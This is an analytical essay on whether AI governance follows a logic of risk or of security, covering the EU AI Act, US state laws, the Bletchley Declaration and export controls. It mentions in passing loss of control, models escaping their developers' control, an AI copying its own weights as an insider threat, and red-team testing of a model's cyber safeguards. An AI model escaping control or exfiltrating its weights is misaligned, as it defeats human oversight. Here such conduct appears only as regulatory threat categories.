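Downer recommends that governments listen to several kinds of expert instead of a single authoritative voice, and that they build resilience as well as calculate risk. He adds that restraint may sometimes be the only responsible policy. This advice fits engineered pandemics and the loss of control over AI better than everyday cybercrime, where defenders can learn from frequent smaller attacks.

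Restraint also has risks, which someone must compare with those of proceeding. When American nuclear regulators set their safety goals in 1983, they considered the danger of coal, the main alternative source of electricity. A government that forbids an AI model would likewise have to ask what people will use instead. Even so, a missing estimate does not give companies permission to proceed, because they cannot claim to have shown that a risk is acceptable if nobody can calculate it.

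### Who sets the tolerance?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI developers and safety organisations of taking over the public's decision about how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a danger and leave elected institutions to decide how much of it people must accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the ordinary risks of daily life, but he had no authority to impose it.

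Nuclear power and aviation mostly keep these roles apart. American nuclear regulators consulted the public on their safety goals, and an aircraft manufacturer must show the authorities that each design meets requirements the manufacturer did not write. Engineers also grade protective systems by how often they fail when needed. Khlaaf and Myers West describe four grades, of which the strictest allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands and the weakest allows up to one in ten. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, and a failure rate of 8.5% would put it in the weakest grade. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's testers wrote their prompts to defeat the safeguard and the company had other protections behind it. However, no public body had set a grade for OpenAI to meet.

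Their sharpest criticism concerns military AI. They argue that talk of an arms race with China and of existential danger has justified rapid adoption and weaker safety standards, while companies have kept using terms such as "safety case" without their engineering meaning. If they are right, securitizing language has directly damaged risk management, because the supposed emergency becomes a reason to accept a less reliable system. This would happen if, for example, an army rushed an untested targeting program into service because it feared a rival.

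The criticism is strongest where companies use words such as "acceptable" without a number or any public discussion, as most of the twelve frameworks in SaferAI's study did. It explains companies' motives less well, since a company may publish a vague threshold because it cannot estimate the risk, without wanting lower standards. Khlaaf and Myers West also regard much of the concern about dangerous capabilities as speculative. That view is harder to defend for cyberattacks now that Astra, at least in OpenAI's own tests, has found and exploited previously unreported flaws.

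Developers have a reasonable case for setting risk limits themselves as long as governments have not set any. A company accepts some risk with every release, so if it sets no explicit limit, it is still applying one without disclosing it. Its staff know the model best and can revise a policy faster than a legislature can pass a law. Koessler and colleagues accept part of this case. They urge companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds now, but they regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set them.

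This case justifies a temporary arrangement, but it does not give companies the right to make the final decision. Knowing a model helps a company estimate the risk but gives it no special insight into how much danger strangers should bear. The company also profits from the release, while much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. The Delphi experts similarly rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave developers and governments the main responsibility for reducing them. That responsibility does not by itself include the authority to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

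Estimating the risk and deciding how much is acceptable could be left to different bodies. Some participants in the risk-modelling workshop wanted developers to produce the basic estimates and independent evaluators to challenge them. Jackson and colleagues add that no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it. A legislature or regulator could then set the tolerance. Recent laws define which AI risks count as catastrophic or systemic but leave most of the assessment method to others.

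There is no single correct limit on risk for a public body to adopt. Regulators have set limits by looking at the risks people accept when they drive, by copying other industries or, more rarely, by weighing costs against benefits. The survey's limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people differ by a factor of 100,000, because they depend on the type of activity and the country as well as the danger. The benefits of AI are especially hard to measure because a scientific discovery may be worth far more to the public than the developer earns from it.

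Most proposals limit the risk that each new model adds, which allows the gradual build-up of danger that SaferAI's researchers warned about. If each release is compared with a world that already contains the previous models, ten successive releases could each add 0.8 in 10,000 and stay within the invented limit. Together they would raise the yearly chance of a successful attack from 2 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000. Even a well-intentioned company could not cap this total alone, because that would require authority over all the developers. A national regulator would still be deciding for many people it does not represent, since an epidemic would cross borders.

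## How do laws and international agreements treat AI as a risk?

A legislature, unlike a company, can bind every developer in its territory, but it has to describe a danger before regulating it. European, American and international texts mostly describe AI as a source of risk, but they give much less detail about how much risk is too much.

### The four tiers of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Lingevičius notes that it defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A risk threshold uses the same two quantities, but the legislators set no numerical limit and instead sorted uses of AI into four tiers.

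| Tier | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour | Ban |
| High risk | Choosing between job applicants, or assessing asylum claims | Strict duties before and after sale |
| Limited risk | A chatbot that people might mistake for a person | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | A spam filter | No new duties |

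The tiers mainly depend on what a system is for. A company can use image recognition to sort holiday photographs without special duties, but a border agency that uses it to identify travellers must follow the high-risk rules. As Fry (2025) explains in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout the product's life, including those from foreseeable misuse. The provider must also pass an assessment before sale, enter the system in a public register, and repeat the assessment after any substantial change. Corry associated this kind of lasting, repetitive work with riskification.

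The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the delay is 16 months, to December 2027, for listed uses such as recruitment, and 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

### Can a ban be part of risk management?

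The original Act banned eight practices, including social scoring, recognising emotions at work or school, and indiscriminately collecting facial images to build recognition databases. The 2026 amendment adds two bans from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material and systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

Some of these bans are compatible with riskification, which normally leaves some residual risk, even though a ban seems to aim for none. They remove one condition that makes harm possible and leave the rest to ordinary management. For example, a database of scraped faces injures nobody by itself, but it would let a stalker or a police force identify almost any passer-by. Banning it is like banning houses on the lowest land behind a dike while still accepting some risk of flooding in the town.

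Legislators banned social scoring and abuse images, by contrast, because they object to the practices themselves, and they would object even if nobody could predict any later damage. "Unacceptable risk" is a poor name for that judgement because it suggests that someone has estimated a probability and found it too high. Fry, drawing on the legal scholar Julia Black, argues that the language of risk also fits badly where nobody can calculate how likely or how serious a technology's effects would be. A ban based on rights avoids this difficulty because it does not require such an estimate.

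None of these bans is an exceptional measure, since legislators passed them by the usual procedure. The exemptions, however, are based on security arguments. Police may not normally use AI to identify people in public places in real time, but they may do so to find a missing person, prevent a foreseeable terrorist attack or identify a suspect in a serious crime. The Act also exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes. Its risk rules are therefore weakest, or do not apply, where governments most readily claim that survival is at stake.

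### General-purpose models and the compute presumption

Sorting AI by its purpose does not work well for a general-purpose model, because the developer cannot list everything that customers will do with it. The Act therefore sets separate duties for such models. All providers must meet rules on documentation and copyright, with some exemptions for openly released models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

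The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model.

Regulators cannot observe these capabilities in advance, so they start from the amount of computation used in training. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations is about six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, while using 20 trillion tokens would raise the total to about 1.2 × 10^25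 and put the model above it.

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can try to persuade the Commission that the model lacks the relevant capabilities. This shifts the burden of proof to the provider. The shift is much milder than in the Belmarsh detentions, because a provider can offer test results and mainly risks losing time and money.

Training computation is easy to measure but only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on systemic risk assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face these duties. In 2025, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years, many of them far from the frontier. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, consider capability-based measures, or make the presumption quicker to challenge.

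The duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to a model and ordering its recall, began a year later.

### Tiers, criteria and margins in the Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code, which the European Commission published as *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories. If their models fall under the Act, they must show compliance in other ways.

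The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out a cycle in which a provider identifies the systemic risks from its model, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the provider adds safeguards and begins again. It must complete the cycle before putting the model on the market, keep monitoring it afterwards, and review its whole framework at least once a year.

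The provider must define risk tiers for four specified dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each tier must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do. A shared list limits a company's freedom to choose which dangers it assesses. For example, OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework, but as a signatory it must still assess manipulation.

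The provider must also apply a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests missed some of its ability, or the safeguards fail. Suppose a model completes 40% of the tasks in a cyber test and a company's next tier starts at 60%. If earlier models gained 15 points after release through better tools, and the company's tests usually understated ability by 10 points, a cautious assessor would treat the score as 65% and place the model in the higher tier. The chapter does not prescribe this calculation or any minimum margin, so another company could justify a smaller adjustment.

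The chapter defines a "systemic risk source" as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or with others. It lists a model's capabilities, its tendencies and the circumstances of its use as such factors. This wording comes very close to Corry's conditions of possibility of harm. The drafters also preferred "risk modelling" to "threat modelling", but only because "threat modelling" has a special meaning in cybersecurity.

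The chapter also invokes the precautionary principle, especially where scientific data are insufficient for a complete assessment. Signatories accept that they should extrapolate from current trends when looking for risks, and they must estimate when their models will pass the next tier. Another principle requires assessment and safeguards to be proportionate to the risk. Together, these provisions resemble the version of precaution in the Rio Declaration.

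The rules on protecting model weights require the provider to plan for enemies, including attackers outside the company. The chapter describes one type of attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million euros. It also counts an AI model that copies its own weights as an insider threat. But describing an attacker this specifically lets engineers test a defence against a known level of skill, which makes the attacker one more condition to plan for.

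Under the Code, a provider may proceed only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain whether a model's benefits justify its remaining risk, whereas the Code's rule does not mention benefits and is more precautionary in that respect. However, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers themselves decide what level of risk is acceptable. They have to set their criteria in advance, but a company could choose lax criteria and follow them perfectly.

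The European AI Office can challenge such a choice, since each provider must send it a report that justifies the choice and states when the justification would no longer hold. Challenging one takes people who understand frontier models. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also worried that nobody there had the job of watching for new developments, because urgent deadlines took up everyone's time. In effect, they were asking for the kind of institutional support that Dutch flood policy has.

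### Europe as a fortress

Lingevičius's 2025 dissertation at Vilnius University is the fullest application of Corry's framework to AI. He analysed 75 EU documents from April 2018 to August 2024 and interviewed 11 officials and experts, then coded 658 passages in this material that referred to risk. He looked for the three elements in Corry's scheme and added a fourth because Corry had been unclear about how riskification distinguishes dangers inside a society from those outside it.

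- **Referent objects.** EU institutions mainly sought to protect fundamental rights and the democratic political system.
- **Conditions of possibility of harm.** They worried about intrusive surveillance, discrimination and machines that might act without human control.
- **Governance programme.** They proposed regulation, assessments and human oversight of AI decisions.
- **International engagement.** They wanted to lead in setting standards while competing with other powers.

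Lingevičius considers the governance programme technocratic because it seeks security through expert assessment, standard procedures and responsibilities spread across many bodies. Barquet and colleagues had found a similar loss of public argument in city climate policy. Lingevičius adds that a programme that looks technical is easier to offer to the rest of the world, since other governments can adopt it without seeming to adopt European politics.

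His interviews give good reason to doubt that the tiers were purely technical. EU bodies wrote of "objective criteria" and a solid methodology, but a Commission official told him that sorting the risks was political and "not a scientific exercise." An EU Council official recalled heavy lobbying over which uses belonged in which tier. The Commission had also drawn on a German proposal for a five-level risk pyramid.

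European legislators made a political choice when they banned some uses of AI and permitted others. In doing so, they were doing the job that Chauncey Starr assigned to elected institutions. The problem is presenting that choice as a scientific result, because citizens who disagree with it may then think it is not open to debate.

Lingevičius describes the EU's self-image as a fortress. European rules bind everyone inside and every company that wants to enter, and the EU also tries to depend less on other powers and persuade them to follow its approach. The AI Act supports the first part of this image because it applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that provider is established (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

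Lingevičius argues that the EU documents take an antagonistic view of AI, presenting it as an "Other" over which people must keep control. He calls this concern agentic security. If he is right, the EU describes AI in terms that have some features of securitization but responds with routine measures. The evidence for that description is weaker than the evidence for the routine response. Many of the passages he cites concern surveillance or profiling by governments and technology companies, which an official could condemn without regarding the software as an adversary.

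The study also has limits as evidence about frontier AI. Only about a fifth of the people Lingevičius approached agreed to an interview, and he chose not to interview politicians. His documents mostly concern particular uses of AI, and the period he studied ended before the Code of Practice appeared. He shows convincingly that EU institutions presented AI in general as a risk to be governed over the long term, but the Code is better evidence of how they treat the most capable models.

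### Risk as a way of making a market

The political scientist Regine Paul explains the same tiers in economic terms. She argues that risk-based regulation helps the Commission build a common and competitive European market for AI, because one set of rules prevents each country from writing its own and the tiers justify leaving most products alone. She also reports that officials described the high-risk categories partly as rules of thumb.

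Both history and interviews support this reading. Fry traces the popularity of risk-based regulation to Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers wanted to relieve industry of rules they considered excessive. A member of the Commission's expert group on AI told Lingevičius that the risk-based approach was a way to keep Europe competitive, and the Commission claimed that the vast majority of AI systems carried almost no risk.

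Paul and Lingevičius agree that the tiers are political but disagree about what drives them. If Paul is right, much of the Act counts as politicization in Corry's terms, because legislators were balancing safety against growth. The July 2026 amendment is a partial test of her account. The EU postponed the high-risk duties and simplified paperwork for smaller companies, which fits her account. It also added two bans and kept the general-purpose duties already in force, which fits less well.

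Her account explains the rules for ordinary uses better than those for frontier models, because a legislator concerned only with the market would have had little reason to require safety margins or forecasts of dangerous capabilities. Common rules can still serve both the market and safety, since a company may prefer one strict European standard to 27 national ones.

### Catastrophe in American state law

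American states including California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have also legislated on frontier AI. California's law, which has applied since 1 January 2026, is built around catastrophic risk rather than tiers like the EU's. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident.

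The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. The words about contributing to harm describe a condition of possibility, as when a model helps a terrorist. A model that commits the crime itself is a direct cause of harm, so this part of the definition is closer to the language of securitization.

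The requirements are nevertheless those of risk management. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and its main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, explain their capability thresholds and safeguards, and report on new models before releasing them. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers.

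California's law sets a threshold for how severe a risk must be, but no limit on how probable it can be. The standard "foreseeable and material" excludes far-fetched dangers but does not specify whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of 50 deaths is acceptable. Each company decides this in its own framework, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the company fails to follow that framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it may also give cautious lawyers a reason to recommend vaguer ones.

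New York's original bill went further and would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have decided that a danger was too great even if the company had accepted it. The legislature later replaced much of the text with provisions modelled on California's and removed the prohibition. The amended law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report most incidents within 72 hours, faster than California does, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

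Neither the Californian nor the New York law requires developers to get a licence before releasing a model. Both laws focus on sudden, large-scale harm and leave discrimination, surveillance and the gradual concentration of power to other laws. California also excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. National defence is largely exempt, as it is in Europe, although here the main reason may be that a state has little authority over the federal government.

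In all these systems an incident leads first to a report, and the deadlines give a rough sense of the expected pace. Signatories of the European Code have two days to report that a model was involved in serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The European report must include a root cause analysis, which directs attention to the conditions that allowed the harm as well as to whoever caused it.

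### Bletchley and the science of AI risk

In November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) at Bletchley Park in England. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it.

The declaration's signatories applied the word "urgent" mainly to understanding the risks and possible responses. They agreed to identify shared dangers, build scientific evidence about them, and develop "risk-based policies" that could differ by country. The declaration's language might prepare an audience for emergency powers, but the signatories named no enemy and announced no exceptional measures. The declaration also opens with AI's benefits and recommends a "pro-innovation" approach, so it mixes riskification with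 politicization.

The Bletchley Declaration named no enemy, which probably helped rivals to sign it. American and Chinese officials could both accept that poorly understood models might cause a disaster, but if the declaration had blamed either country, at least one would have refused to sign. The trade-off was that it bound nobody to a limit. At the Seoul summit six months later, companies promised to set thresholds.

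A British ministerial statement to Parliament said that, as a follow-up to the Bletchley summit, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report to build a shared understanding of frontier AI. This became the International AI Safety Report, whose second full edition appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, reviewing evidence on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, as well as on unreliable systems and the effects of AI on jobs.

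The report frames AI in terms close to pure riskification. It discusses how capabilities, weak safeguards and uncertain tests could combine to produce harm, and it examines ways to make society more resilient as well as ways to control models. It does not recommend particular policies. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for better evidence may leave people exposed.

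More research alone cannot resolve this dilemma, because governments must decide what to do before the results arrive. The Rio version of precaution offers part of an answer, but scientists cannot decide how much a government should spend to avoid a disaster of unknown probability. Neither the Bletchley signatories nor the report set a level of risk at which governments would have to act together.

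## Has AI governance mostly followed the logic of risk?

The EU's tiers, California's law and the Bletchley Declaration all treat AI mainly as a source of risk. However, legislators and diplomats wrote them, and officials who deal with defence or trade may describe AI differently. Two studies that systematically compared AI policy texts found plenty of risk language, but neither shows by itself that governments have followed the logic of risk.

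### Threat and risk in American documents

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 speech acts about AI in the United States, including government orders and reports, statements by scientific groups and independent experts, and articles from CNN and *The New York Times*. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and recorded which codes appeared together. They treated named adversaries and calls for urgent action as signs of threat logic, and references to underlying causes, everyday dangers and conventional regulation as signs of risk logic.

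Two official documents show the clearest contrast. In President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, "regulation" made up 20.32% of all codings and "militarization" 1.60%. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.34% and "militarization" 10.67%. The Commission also referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the order mostly followed the logic of risk, while the Commission mostly followed the logic of threat.

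The Commission's conclusions support this classification better than the percentages do. ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation* quotes the 2021 final report, in which the Commission warned that America's technological predominance was "under threat" and that China could overtake the United States within a decade. Even so, the Commission did not propose treating China purely as an enemy. The journalist Klein reported that it thought the United States could compete without ending joint research or cutting off all trade in technology.

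The percentages are harder to interpret because they partly reflect what each document is about. "Militarization" accounted for 43.7% of the codings in a Congressional Research Service report, four times the Commission's share, although the Service writes neutral briefings for legislators. A document can score highly by describing how armies use AI, whether or not its writers want emergency measures.

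The study's counts of codes that appear together are more informative. "Regulation" appeared alongside about 5.8% of the "risk" codings but only 1.8% of the "threat" codings. The rates for "militarization" were 2.4% with "risk", 2.9% with "threat" and 7.1% with "adversary". In these documents, a named adversary was a better sign of military thinking than the word "threat". This fits the first of the five diagnostic questions, whether the source of harm is an enemy or a set of conditions.

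Two of the 25 speech acts used neither riskification nor securitization, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify both as politicization. One was a 2024 State Department statement that mentioned no threat, future risk or object in need of protection.

The sample is small, entirely American and ends in 2024. The researchers looked for government documents that discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. This suits a study of security language, but it means the sample cannot show how common such language is in AI policy as a whole. The order that best illustrates the logic of risk also lasted less than 15 months, because President Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

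Frequent use of the word "risk" does not show that AI governance follows the logic of risk. In October 2026, Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, took charge of the government's AI policy. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the risk of not being first is high", particularly because of America's adversaries. A word count would include this as risk language, but Clayton was describing a race against adversaries.

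A measure's legal basis can also differ from its language. Biden's order described AI as a risk and required developers to report on their largest training runs, a duty that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare to ordinary rules for medicines and aircraft. But Biden imposed this duty under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress created for security emergencies and that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

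### The extinction statement

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as threat-based macrosecuritization, which is securitization on behalf of humanity, because it describes an existential danger, calls for urgent action and compares AI to nuclear war, which governments have met with exceptional measures. They classify three statements by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, as risk-based. In those statements, from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, the scientists also warned of catastrophe, but they argued that technical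 research and careful international governance could reduce most of the danger, and they did not ask for extraordinary measures.

The Dialogues group and the Center for AI Safety described equally severe dangers, but only the Dialogues set out a programme. Their Beijing statement said that AI might pose "existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", which is as grave as extinction. The Center for AI Safety's statement was a single sentence that ranked the danger.

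Judged by the diagnostic questions, the extinction statement looks less like securitization than Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest. It names no enemy, gives no date and contains no call to suspend normal rules. "Mitigating" a risk means reducing it, which may leave some of it in place. The comparison with pandemics is ambiguous, since governments respond to pandemics with routine disease surveillance as well as lockdowns. The statement is best read as an attempt to make an audience take the danger seriously without specifying which kind of politics should follow.

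### Safety in European, American and Chinese texts

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked beyond the United States. They used a computer to map which words appeared near one another in official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The paper is a preprint submitted to a conference in January 2026.

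Their program moved a window of 15 words through each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. Common words often meet by chance, so Guo and Zhang adjusted for this with a score called normalised pointwise mutual information:

score = log₂[P(x,y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x,y)

P(x) and P(y) are the shares of windows that contain each word, and P(x,y) is the share that contains both. If two words each appeared in 10% of windows, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they appeared together in 5%, the score would be 0.54. A score of zero means the words appear together only as often as they would by chance, and a score of one means they always appear together.

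The analysis linked words with positive scores into a network of 50 terms for each jurisdiction, then identified the term with the most links, the most influential terms (those linked to other influential terms), and the terms closest to "safety".

| | Most links | Most influential terms | Closest to "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | "High risk", linked to 18 of 49 other terms | Conformity assessment, notified bodies, quality management | Health, security |
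| **United States** | "Risk", 19 of 49 | Education, employment, finance | Robustness, reliability |
| **China** | *Anquan* (safety or security), 14 of 49 | Generated content, labelling | Stability, evaluation |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. In their account, the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that it makes international coordination very difficult, even when all sides want it.

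The European result is well supported. "Health" occurs 83 times in the EU texts, often near "safety", and the influential terms all concern checking a product before sale.

The American result is much weaker than it looks from the scores. Guo and Zhang used a 15-word window that moves one word at a time, so each occurrence of a word normally falls into 15 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appeared in exactly 15 windows of the American texts, which suggests that each occurred just once, near "safety". The claim that Americans understand safety as an engineering property rests largely on those two mentions. "Risk" was also only one link ahead of "rights" and "AI", so one or two more documents could have changed the order.

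The Chinese result depends partly on the language. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) explains that the Chinese word *anquan* covers AI safety, AI security, cybersecurity and several kinds of engineering safety. A word with so many meanings will connect technical terms to political ones even if officials keep the subjects apart. "Stability", the closest neighbour of *anquan*, appears about nine times and can mean a machine running steadily as well as social order.

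Guo and Zhang's wider claim also calls for caution. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) coded 44 American and Chinese documents by hand and found strong or moderate overlap between the two countries' positions on some risks and governance approaches. Different procedures may make cooperation harder but not impossible.

Guo and Zhang start from the premise that governments have already securitized AI, and ask what happened next. They did not test whether their texts describe AI as a threat or as a risk. Their data fit the premise poorly. Conformity assessment, technical documentation, grading and filing are all routine procedures, and nothing in the results points to exceptional measures. In the EU texts, "safety" was slightly closer to "risk" (0.18) than to "threat" (0.14).

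The European results moderately support the view that AI governance follows the logic of risk, and the Chinese results give it some support. The American results are weak evidence either way, because none of the 50 terms refers to China, the armed forces or an adversary. The American texts are mostly about rights, privacy and automated systems, and a sample with more documents on defence and trade might have given a very different picture.

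### Chip controls, security directives and two renamed institutes

The policies that such samples leave out are the strongest evidence against a general move towards risk. In October 2022, the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, mainly to slow China's military modernisation. Two years later, Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI for defence and intelligence agencies. In 2025, Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. The table applies the diagnostic questions to each.

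| | Enemy or conditions? | Imminent or possible? | Suspends normal rules? | Eliminate or tolerate? | End date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip export controls** | Enemy: China's armed forces | Possible | Not directly, but normal checks are weak | Tolerates sales of weaker chips | None |
| **2024 security memorandum** | Both | Possible | No, but part of it is secret | Forbids a few uses and manages others | None |
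| **UK institute's new name** | Both: malicious users and the models themselves | Possible | No | Tolerates some risk | None |
| **US institute's new name** | Both: testable risks and adversaries' systems | Mostly possible | No | Tolerates some risk | None |

Export controls are the closest to securitization, because they target a specific rival state and try to keep something from it. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the Copenhagen School's theory to advanced AI, treats American restrictions such as visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as successful securitization. The same reasoning applies to the chip controls, since the government persuaded its audience that a rival's progress in AI justified a serious break with free trade.

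It is less clear whether the controls are exceptional. The Commerce Department acted under a 2018 law, through published rules and a licensing office that handles applications every day. But that law exempts export controls from the usual requirement to consult the public and from much judicial review. Congress had removed some normal checks in advance, so officials did not have to break any rules. This matches the Paris School's description of security through routine bureaucratic practice.

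The government later bargained over the export controls as well. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China if the United States received 25% of the revenue. This was an ordinary political trade-off, since a government that believed those chips threatened the nation's survival would have little reason to allow their sale for a share of the revenue.

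The 2024 memorandum combined the logics of securitization and risk. It directed agencies to adopt AI faster, protect American developers from foreign spies and keep the country ahead of its rivals. It also had a classified annex, and such secrecy is typical of securitization. But an accompanying framework applied the tools of risk management even inside the security agencies. It banned some uses of AI, such as removing human control from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required testing and risk assessments for others.

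The renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute is weaker evidence of securitization than it first appears. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he used the language of threat, promising protection from people who would use AI against Britain's "institutions, democratic values, and way of life". But he also said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

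The institute did address a narrower range of dangers after it was renamed. According to eWeek, its original goal in 2023 was to "explore all the risks", including social harms. In 2025 the government said that the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on criminal misuse. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that this change gave affected members of the public fewer ways to challenge the institute's work. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) read the partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military uses of frontier AI.

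But the government still described conditions that could lead to harm, as well as enemies. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come from "the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them. He asked the institute to build up evidence and test models, and gave it no emergency powers. The renamed institute still practises riskification, but it covers fewer dangers and has closer ties to the security services.

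The American change had a different motive. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. He complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports that he promised to free innovators from such limits. Lutnick accused his predecessors, in effect, of false securitization and offered a return to ordinary commerce.

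His instructions to the Center were more mixed. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), it would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would also look for foreign influence through "adversaries' AI systems". The first task is risk management, but the word "demonstrable" makes it less precautionary by excluding harms that nobody has yet demonstrated. The second treats a foreign rival as the source of harm. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie nevertheless saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name, and the Center still tests frontier models.

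### The answer in each area

**Company policy** comes closest to riskification, with its thresholds, tests and safeguards. When developers depart from the logic of risk, they usually move towards ordinary trade-offs, as Anthropic did when it changed its promise to pause.

Where domestic AI law exists, it mostly follows the logic of risk, as in Europe, California and China's system of grading and registering AI services. But politicians have also politicized it by weakening or delaying rules to help industry. The American federal government has gone further in that direction. In September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

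The Super Intelligence Force, which Clayton now leads, shows how the logics can mix in domestic policy. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) lists its leaders as an intelligence chief, a Pentagon official, a consumer protection regulator and the head of the government's personnel office. They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and will also consider how to use existing government powers to respond better to AI-related hacks. The choice of leader suggests a security logic, but the tasks so far are ordinary administration.

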